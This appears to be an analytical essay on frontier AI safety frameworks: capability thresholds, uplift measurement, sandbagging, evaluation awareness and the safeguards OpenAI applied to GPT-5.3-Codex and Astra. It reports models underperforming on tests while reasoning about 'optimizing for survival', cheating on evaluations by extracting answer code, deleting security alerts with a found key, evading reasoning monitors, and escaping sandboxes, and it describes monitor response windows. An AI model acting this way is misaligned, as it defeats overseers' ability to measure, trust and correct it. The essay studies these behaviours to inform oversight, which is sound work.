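AISI's result shows that Mythos Preview can automate an attack on a network like the simulated one in the test, but it doesn't settle whether the model could break into the many hardened real-world systems that OpenAI's Critical level describes. CSIS points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises. Anthropic, which made the model, has no cyber threshold that such a result could cross.

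### Why uplift has no clear meaning when the model is the actor

CSIS recommends that US agencies develop tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Measuring uplift requires knowing how often each group succeeds without the model.

When the model is the actor, measuring that rate makes no sense, because without the model there is nobody left to try the attack with the tools of 2021. The success rate without the model is zero by definition, however easy the task is, so the uplift is just the model's own success rate. Expressing uplift as a ratio, as in "four times as likely", would mean dividing by zero.

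Testers could choose a different baseline. Comparing the model with an earlier one would show how fast the company's models are improving, and comparing it with a professional hacker would show whether its skill is unusual. But neither would show whether the model could cause a catastrophe by itself, which depends on its absolute ability.

The same problem affects one of OpenAI's conditions for giving a danger its own thresholds, that the harm must be "net new". A harm is net new if it would be impossible at that scale, at that cost or by that threat actor without frontier AI. This condition excludes some terrorist plots, because they were already possible in 2021. But an attack by a misaligned frontier model always meets it, because the threat actor is the frontier AI.

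Thinking in terms of a baseline can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax them if another company releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable protections. It must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other company, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. The rule is reasonable for misuse, because criminals could use the other company's model anyway. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because another company's unguarded model doesn't make OpenAI's own model any less likely to attack something. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should account for this difference, but only if whoever applies it considers both human attackers and the model itself.

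Even for human attackers, uplift thresholds are vague about how much help is too much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, finds it unclear what share of novices a model would have to help to reach High in biology. Even if Hong and colleagues' 1.4-fold estimate were exactly right, it wouldn't be obvious whether that counts as the "meaningful" assistance OpenAI has in mind.

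Thresholds that describe what a model can do autonomously also use vague terms, such as "reasonably hardened". But testers can pick a set of targets, say which ones they count as reasonably hardened, and report how many of those the model broke into.

### What a low uplift score rules out

An uplift test can still limit what the model might do alone, depending on whose uplift it measures.

Let *w* be the chance that a person succeeds without the model, *p* the chance that they succeed with it, and *s* the chance that the model succeeds by itself. Uplift is *p* − *w*. If the person can simply hand the task over and let the model run, then *p* must be at least as high as *s*. It follows that

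*s* ≤ *w* + uplift

For example, suppose novices succeed 2% of the time without the model and 5% with it. The uplift is 3 points, and the model can't succeed more than 5% of the time by itself. If experts succeed 40% of the time without the model and 42% with it, the uplift is only 2 points, but the model alone might succeed up to 42% of the time. Low uplift is therefore strong evidence that the model can do little by itself when the people tested are novices, but almost no evidence when they are experts.

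This is compatible with the argument by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind that a model too weak to cause severe harm with a skilled human is probably too weak to do so alone. Their argument is about *p*, what the person and the model can achieve together. A threshold for expert uplift measures how much the model adds to what the expert could do alone, which can be tiny even when *p* is large.

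The inequality holds only if testers let participants hand the task over to the model, which isn't possible if it can only give advice in a chat window. The model also has to try as hard for its users as it would for itself, and a misaligned model might not.

Two imaginary models show how the wording matters. The coaching model raises novices' chance of success from 2% to 30%, but it loses track after a few steps when working alone. The solo model succeeds 40% of the time unaided, but raises experts' chances only from 40% to 42%. In each row of the table, the models have these abilities in the relevant field.

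| Threshold | Coaching model | Solo model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological High | Crosses | Crosses if novices in the test can hand the work over |
| OpenAI, biological Critical, expert clause | Does not cross | Does not cross |
| OpenAI, biological Critical, automation clause | Does not cross | Crosses if it can complete the whole process |
| OpenAI, cyber High | Disputable | Crosses |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | Does not cross | Crosses only if it succeeds against many hardened critical systems |
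| Anthropic, known weapons | Crosses | Crosses if novices in the test can hand the work over |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Does not cross | Crosses if it can replace a world-leading specialist |
| Google DeepMind, weapons (2025) | Crosses if the extra expected harm is severe | Crosses on the same condition, if testers measure people with few resources |

A model that can carry out an attack alone crosses more of the uplift thresholds than one might expect. A novice becomes dangerous with a model that does everything, so thresholds about novices will usually cover such a model even though their wording doesn't refer to a model acting alone. They may miss it if the company tests only with questions and answers. The clause about experts is the only one that misses it however good the test is.

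The coaching model shows the opposite problem, a gap in protection against human attackers. AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks requires automation, so a model could give human hackers a large boost before it reached that level. OpenAI might answer that a model reaches High by removing bottlenecks to cyber operations "including by" automating them, which leaves room for other ways. On either reading, autonomy wording alone covers misuse poorly. The biological Critical level has a better form, with a clause for each kind of ability, but in biology OpenAI uses that form only at the top level.

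### Whether a model without hands can make a weapon

A model making a biological weapon on its own is still largely hypothetical, because somebody has to do the physical work. The usual argument against considering only uplift to human attackers is that a misaligned model could use an automated laboratory or recruit people.

Some companies run laboratories that carry out experiments ordered online. METR mentions that a future model might use such a "cloud biology lab" to make a biological threat. OpenAI's automation clause covers this directly. The novice thresholds cover it indirectly, because a model that could run a laboratory for itself could also run it for a beginner. However, testers would see this ability only if they connected the model to laboratory equipment.

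If the model recruits people to do the physical work, the result depends on who they are. A single recruited novice following the model's instructions is in much the same position as a participant in Hong and colleagues' trial, so low novice uplift would limit this route as well.

The limit is weaker if the model hires several skilled technicians, each doing one innocent-looking step without knowing the purpose. In an uplift trial like Hong and colleagues', each participant is a beginner attempting the whole sequence. The model would also need to find, pay, persuade and coordinate people, which a biology test doesn't measure. OpenAI recognises this ability in its description of long-range autonomy, which includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", but long-range autonomy is one of the areas it studies without having set a threshold.

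A recent project gives some evidence of how much physical work remains. According to CSIS, researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS concludes that it is hard to argue that rogue agents will soon be able to manufacture bioweapons. That seems right for now, but the difficulty may not last, because the models did much of the design and laboratories already sell some of the remaining steps, such as DNA synthesis.

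Those services also offer a way to stop an attack regardless of who is behind it. A supplier that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences can refuse an order from a misaligned model as readily as one from a terrorist. The US government has a framework for this screening, but CSIS says the updated version, due in August 2025, remains unfinished.

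## Whether the test result can be trusted if the model is misaligned

Even a threshold that describes the model's own ability takes effect only if testers measure that ability correctly. A score records what a model did in the test. To treat it as a measure of what the model can do, testers must assume that the model did its best, or that they would have noticed if it hadn't.

For misuse, the test result can mostly be trusted, because a criminal who uses the model later has no part in the test. The main exception is someone with access to the model who gets it to hide an ability. A misaligned model, however, takes the test itself, and the result helps decide how tightly people will restrict it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that such a model might underperform to improve its chances of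 release or to reduce monitoring. Researchers have already shown that people can make models underperform on chosen tests.

A model can hide an ability by sandbagging, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks unless it cheats. Sandbagging therefore makes low scores less trustworthy, while high scores remain as trustworthy as before. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers think a new model has a 50% chance of being above a cyber threshold. Their test gives a high score to 95% of models above the threshold if they try, and to no models below it.

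| Chance that a model above the threshold hides its ability | Chance that a low-scoring model is above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 5% |
| 1% | about 6% |
| 10% | about 13% |
| 50% | about 34% |

A low score is nearly as reassuring as it looks if models very rarely hide their abilities. But if one in ten capable models does, the chance of wrongly clearing a model is more than two and a half times as high.

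A single threshold was attractive mainly because nobody had to determine a model's goals, but the left-hand column brings back part of that question. Testers need to know only whether the model tried on this test, but they can't find out by giving it another test of the same kind.

### What current models notice

To hide an ability on its own initiative, a model has to recognise a test, work out that a high score would lead to something it wants to avoid, and then underperform without being detected. The evidence is strongest for the first step, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In June 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that a model recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. The researchers had asked the model directly whether it was being tested, and answering that question is easier than noticing a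 test unprompted.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, remarked unprompted that it was in an alignment test. Over part of o3's training, such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that this happened while the company was training the model to be more capable, before any safety training.

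However, companies use ability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and on those tests the same kind of remark stayed at zero throughout. The 20.6% figure is therefore weaker evidence against thresholds than it looks. Broader reasoning about how a task is graded or who might be watching, which OpenAI calls metagaming, did rise on both kinds of test.

In one of its experiments, the model answered knowledge questions after learning that a score above a certain level would block its release. In a matching version, a score below that level would block it. During training, the model's reasoning about being tested increased only in the version that rewarded a low score. In that version, the released o3 underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% late in the earlier training. Real tests of dangerous abilities create a similar incentive because a high score brings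 restrictions, although the model may have to work that out.

Apollo found something similar in GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model sometimes underperformed on biology or chemistry questions even when nobody had given it a goal. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its release. OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology, so the low scores couldn't have exempted it from the safeguards for that level.

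Later models seem to be more aware that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found this awareness affecting a choice in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic based this figure on the model's internal workings as well as what it wrote. cheema complains that the company doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a similar rise in Chinese models, from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

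The direction of any distortion in the result is hard to predict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The share of attempts in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

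Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the opposite pattern in six of its own models, which obeyed warnings less often in a test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on the model's guess about the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about obeying warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly.

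Those two studies measured conduct, and neither shows a model deliberately failing a company's own weapons or cyber test. But they show that a score can depend on what the model thinks the test is for, and that testers can't tell which way a score is wrong just from knowing that the model recognised the test.

### Looking for hidden ability

Testers can already correct for some kinds of underperformance because they are visible. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, against its instructions, so Irregular restarted it and let it continue. OpenAI's models sometimes refuse to answer biology questions, as GPT-5.2 did on 30% of one set, and OpenAI counts each refusal as a success when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

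Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to find. The blogger thezvi, who reviews AI companies' safety reports, describes in *Claude Opus 4.6* how Anthropic had a model look for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic assumes that a sandbagging model would probably mention it in its written reasoning at least once. thezvi doubts that this will stay true of the models that matter most.

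The doubt has some basis. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, which tempted o3 to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the earlier training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. That could mean safety training worked, or that the model had stopped writing such thoughts down, and in March 2026 OpenAI couldn't yet tell which. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI had reported by November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

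Another approach, which psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss, looks only at the answers. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing scores at about chance, so someone who does much worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested this on small language models and found that those told to do badly did not avoid the right answers in this way. A score that isn't far below chance therefore doesn't show that a model tried.

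More realistic tests should help, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI can instead replay real conversations with a new model, which are harder to recognise as tests. That works for everyday misbehaviour, but customers' conversations seldom include a full attack on a hardened network, so replaying them gives little evidence of whether a model could carry one out.

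### When the model cheats

A model can also distort its score without underperforming. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR counts the cheating attempts.

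| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. Its usual method makes sense for measuring whether the model can do honest software work. For a cyber threshold, it could hide the ability that matters, because an attacker doesn't follow the rules and breaking into the test is itself hacking.

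OpenAI had a case like this with GPT-5.3-Codex. In one simulated network, the defences raised alerts that would have stopped the model. It found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the exercise. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and fixed the flaw. The model's final result for that network was a fail. The fix was reasonable, because OpenAI wanted to test a different skill. But anyone who read only the pass rate wouldn't know that the model had got past the defences in a way its testers hadn't thought of.

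METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in model capabilities. This kind of cross-check is probably the best defence against sandbagging as well, because a model that programs superbly but can't hack at all would look odd. It works less well when a model makes a sudden jump in one field.

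The model's open cheating partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outside testers can't settle this before release without deep access to a company's internal systems. METR got its own access under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, though METR says OpenAI's review didn't change any of them.

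### What companies do with a score they doubt

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists sandbagging among the areas it studies but has no threshold for. If testers find it, OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes it or using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. OpenAI doesn't explain how to calculate that bound.

The top of METR's widest interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. A company that applied the rule with this as its upper bound would have to treat the model as able to carry out projects far beyond anything METR believed it could do. To get a tighter bound, testers need some results that they know reflect the model's real ability, and in the worst case they have none. The rule also applies only once somebody suspects sandbagging, so it never applies to a model that hides its ability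 well.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, like the April 2025 framework, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities and adds safety margins. This approach requires repeated testing and restricts some models that don't need it. Past improvements in drawing out a model's abilities give testers some idea of how large a margin to leave for later improvements, but testers have no comparable way to estimate how much a model might be hiding.

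A more basic problem with lower bounds is that clearing a model requires an upper bound, since a company has to show that the model's ability is no higher than the threshold. The same document says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A lower bound can help do this if the model tries, because testers can add a margin to its score and check whether the total is still below the threshold. If the model might not have tried, a low score by itself can't rule anything out.

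When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a capability level, its most cautious response is to classify the model at that level. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, the first model it had placed there, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this was not yet a classification, but OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for one.

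Legitimate users, such as security staff, lose access to a model that may never have been dangerous. This problem will grow, because a company whose tests have become too easy can't rule out the next level for any new model.

This approach deals well with honest uncertainty, but it probably wouldn't catch sandbagging, because the doubt in both cases came from a strong performance. OpenAI regards excellent results on three cyber tests as necessary for High. The tests cover hacking contests, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Earlier models fell short on at least one, and OpenAI placed them below High after also considering other evidence. It might have done the same with a model that deliberately did badly on just one test.

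A stricter company could presume that every new model is above the threshold until it has evidence, beyond a low score, that the model isn't. That would close this gap, but the company would have to gather such evidence for many harmless models.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards relying less on scores. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes several layers of protection at each stage, along with safety cases, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow OpenAI's releases. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. It would therefore still monitor a model that had hidden its hacking ability, because the rule applies to frontier models in general and doesn't depend on a model crossing a capability threshold.

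## Whether the required safeguards restrain the model or only its users

Once a company accepts that a model has reached a threshold, it has to put safeguards in place, many of which came from work on harmful users. Comparing two attacks by the same model on a hospital's network shows what these safeguards would do about a misaligned model. In one, a criminal asks the model to break in. In the other, the hospital's IT staff ask it to speed up a slow database, and the model breaks into a server it has no permission to use because that looks like the quickest way to do the job.

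| Safeguard | Against the criminal | Against the model acting unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Strong, though tricks can defeat it | Weak, since nobody has made a harmful request |
| Classifiers on conversations | Catch most dangerous ones | Can work, if they check the model's commands as well as the user's words |
| Account bans | Stop repeat attempts | Almost nothing |
| Vetted access | Keeps many criminals out | Nothing |
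| Security of the weights | Stops theft of the model | Makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Monitoring of actions | Partial | A main defence, if the model can't hide what it is doing |
| Limits on what the model can reach | Weak where users set the limits | A main defence, if the model can't break out |

### What each safeguard acts on

Refusal training works directly against the criminal. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The IT staff's request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. A model that has learned not to write attack code for other people might also become less willing to write it for itself. According to OpenAI's April 2025 framework, robust refusals can limit a misaligned model's use of "its own or another model's capabilities".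 The claim about another model seems sounder, because a misaligned model that asked a second model for help would meet the same refusals as a criminal. Refusals are a less reliable limit on the misaligned model's use of its own capabilities, because they depend on training that has partly failed.

A developer can also remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data or training the model to forget it. This applies equally to a malicious user and a misaligned model. It probably works better for pathogen recipes than for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill.

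Classifiers can also work against both attackers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a slower model, which assesses how dangerous they are. According to OpenAI, the system examines the model's replies and commands to other software as well as the user's messages, so it could detect the break-in that nobody requested. On deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught 88.8% of the dangerous replies, but only about a quarter of the replies it flagged were dangerous. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for ways around the system and found six that each worked on all six forbidden requests. AISI found another in about ten hours.

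These classifiers scan customers' conversations for signs of cyberattacks. They wouldn't flag a model for falsifying its developer's research, and they wouldn't monitor a model working for the developer's own staff unless the company had installed them there too.

OpenAI's response to a detection also matters. It can pass suspicious traffic to a less capable model, which would interrupt either attack. It can also restrict or ban the account. A ban helps if the account belongs to the criminal, but if it belongs to the hospital, the ban punishes the victim and leaves the same model working for every other customer.

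Vetting customers would help even less, because the hospital would pass. OpenAI's framework does not include vetting among the misuse measures it lists as also able to limit a misaligned model. Vetting might make matters worse, because approved customers get a model with fewer restrictions, and an attack by that model that no one requested would meet weaker filters. The effect may be small, because OpenAI still monitors approved customers.

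Encryption and limits on data leaving the network protect the weights from thieves and also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out. But a thief has to get in first, whereas the model already runs inside the network and may hold passwords it needs for its work. OpenAI's framework limits access according to "job functions", which suggests that OpenAI wrote the limits for employees. Protecting the weights wouldn't help the hospital in either case, because the model can attack a server without its weights leaving the network.

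The last two safeguards in the table act on the model's own conduct. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that checks the model's internal activity for warning signs as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Because the target for raising an alert is also 30 minutes, a model could keep going for about an hour, which is long enough to do a lot of damage. When customers use Astra, the monitor stops suspicious activity automatically.

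In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the monitor may then ask the user to review the action. The hospital's IT staff would presumably reject it, but the criminal would approve it. So this step depends on an honest user, much as refusal training depends on a well-behaved model.

Limits on what a model can reach have the same weakness. By default, OpenAI cuts Codex off from the internet and confines it to the user's project, but the user can lift those limits. A criminal would do so, while a misaligned model would have to persuade someone to lift them or break out, which a model with dangerous hacking skills is good at. OpenAI's framework says that a model able to get past sandboxes (sealed-off environments) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". Among other checks, it suggests testing the model against deliberately weakened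 versions of the security controls, because a model that can't beat those probably can't beat the real ones.

### What OpenAI requires at each level

The April 2025 framework assigns these safeguards unevenly.

| Threshold | Security controls | Misuse safeguards | Misalignment safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Yes | Before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cyber, High | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
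| AI self-improvement, High | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Critical in any of the three | Halt development until OpenAI has specified them | Same | Same |

In the cyber row, misuse safeguards apply outside the company and misalignment safeguards inside it. The hospital example falls between the two, because a customer is using the model but isn't the source of the danger. A more general passage partly fills this gap. It commits OpenAI to consider, for every deployment, the plausible ways severe harm could happen, with separate safeguards for a malicious user and a misaligned model. But the passage sets out how to choose safeguards, so the company could follow it and conclude that it needs none against a misaligned model.

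The self-improvement row is odder because security controls are the only requirement it lists for High. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, so it would presumably be working throughout OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's reasoning is that by High the company should have made real progress on the larger investments needed for Critical.

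Misalignment comes up again under long-range autonomy (acting for long periods without human direction), which OpenAI studies but has no threshold for. The entry calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any category. Such a report sets out how severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. Taken literally, the entry could require a report for every model that OpenAI treats as High in biology, even if the model can't act alone. More likely, a model needs the report only if it also has long-range autonomy. The entry is in a column headed "Potential response", so it may not be a firm commitment on either reading.

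To meet the standard for misalignment, OpenAI has to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of five claims:

- The model can't carry out the harm autonomously.
- It reliably acts on human values.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out.
- People or other AI systems watching it would catch and stop the harm.
- The system around it denies it the access it would need.

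One claim per route is enough, but some claims are much stronger than others. Restricted access can hold even if the model is hostile. Claims about values and instructions rest mostly on how the model behaves in tests and past use, and a hostile model could fake that behavior.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High capability in cybersecurity. That should have triggered the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that its cyber work had "thus far focused primarily on misuse risks", which it considered the most immediate.

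For misalignment, OpenAI had a monitoring system, about five months old, that reviewed employees' use of its coding models after the fact. OpenAI thought the monitoring gave some evidence that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But it also said that the system couldn't prevent harm, or stop a model from undermining other safeguards, well enough for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

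OpenAI added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needed these safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

The Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking California's Senate Bill 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Its spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests (tests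 of related abilities), and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law asks so little of companies. They choose their own safety plan and may change it, as long as they don't violate it or lie about it.

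California's Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action seems to have followed. Any fine would have been small for a company then valued at $730 billion. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the maximum as $1 million per violation. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, so this is one side's account. She adds that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording unambiguous, and that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a release.

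The question arose again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

### Which reading fits the text

The framework's entry for High cyber ability lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The risk column describes two dangers. With a High model alone, attackers could automate and multiply their attacks. A model could also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, get past OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring. The safeguards column requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment without mentioning autonomy.

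OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the misalignment safeguards. If they are meant for a model that gets past OpenAI's controls, and getting past those controls requires long-range autonomy, then a model without that autonomy doesn't need the safeguards. The framework also describes the contents of the safeguards column as "guidelines", and under it OpenAI is to choose safeguards based on how harm could plausibly come about.

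The wording counts against OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column states other conditions, such as "for external deployment", but not the one this reading requires. The reading would also make the cyber requirement largely redundant, since the entry on long-range autonomy already calls for a misalignment report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating.

The best evidence is that the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among five claims that can satisfy the requirement for misalignment safeguards. The suggested proof is a set of long-range autonomy tests showing that the model can't act as the threat model describes. So the argument that OpenAI made about GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the safeguards report, where the company has to demonstrate it. If a lack of autonomy meant that no safeguards were required, there would be little reason to list it as a way to satisfy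 the requirement.

In practice, the two readings give different results in only one situation.

| What the evidence says about the model's long-range autonomy | The watchdog's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| It has the ability | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| It lacks the ability | Showing this meets the requirement | No requirement |
| Tests can't settle it | Safeguards required | No requirement, as OpenAI applied it |

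OpenAI was close to the situation in the bottom row. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. The other evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI thought the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks and failed three of the 15 simulated networks, including one about evading defences.

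The disagreement is therefore about who has the burden of proof when the evidence is uncertain. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber ability because it couldn't rule High out. In the same document, it was also uncertain about autonomy but didn't treat the model as High. If it had applied the cautious rule to both, it would have added the misalignment safeguards or held back large-scale internal use until they were in place. The watchdog seems to have the better reading of the text, although OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant.

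Commercial pressure is a reason to expect companies to settle such questions this way. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" when a finding would force a costly slowdown. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The pressure would be greatest for an ability with no settled test, because the company's judgment couldn't be checked against a score. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain benchmark, but a week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the rule didn't apply to a model for coding.

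The legal position has changed since February because OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and identifies it as its official framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework would therefore probably no longer break the law, and a complaint like the Midas Project's would probably have to rest on the newer document. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for similarly keeping a detailed voluntary policy alongside a less detailed one written for the law.

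### What happened when a model reached Critical

The April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified its safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update.

- **7 August 2026.** OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, and introduced monitoring of every use in which Astra acts as an agent, including in training.
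- **18 August.** It announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads.
- **28 August.** It restarted the largest run under new safety and security requirements.
- **1 September.** It designated Astra Critical and said that the safeguards were sufficient for release.
- **3 September.** It began the rollout.

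Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as having committed the company to a pause. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI never fully halted work on Astra, because work that met the new requirements continued. The two-week pause doesn't fit the Critical rule neatly either, because OpenAI later described it as following the Hugging Face intrusion, in which Astra played no part.

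OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It had not concluded that Astra was Critical until 1 September, and by then it had specified its safeguards, so the duty to halt never took effect. But in February it had treated a threshold as met because it couldn't rule that out. By that practice, Astra would have counted as Critical from 7 August, and development should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a standard. OpenAI could answer that it announced stricter controls on 7 August. The framework doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't set out what a Critical standard has to contain or how outsiders would know that OpenAI had specified one.

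The safeguards covered the two "pathways" that OpenAI said it had to deal with: malicious people using Astra, and the model taking unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI said the second pathway applied inside the company as well as outside it.

OpenAI relied on classifiers, the stronger refusals described above, and monitoring that covers more of a high-risk user's history to guard against misuse. It also applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features.

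OpenAI added training, monitoring and containment to guard against misalignment. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment test that a model must pass before employees use it, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and isolated the systems it ran on. For outside customers, it added monitoring for misalignment that runs whenever Astra uses tools.

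This addresses the risk of a misaligned model much more fully than what GPT-5.3-Codex had in February, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be for a less capable model. Of the five claims that the framework accepts, OpenAI can no longer claim that the model lacks autonomous ability, since a Critical model by definition can attack without a person guiding it. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer.

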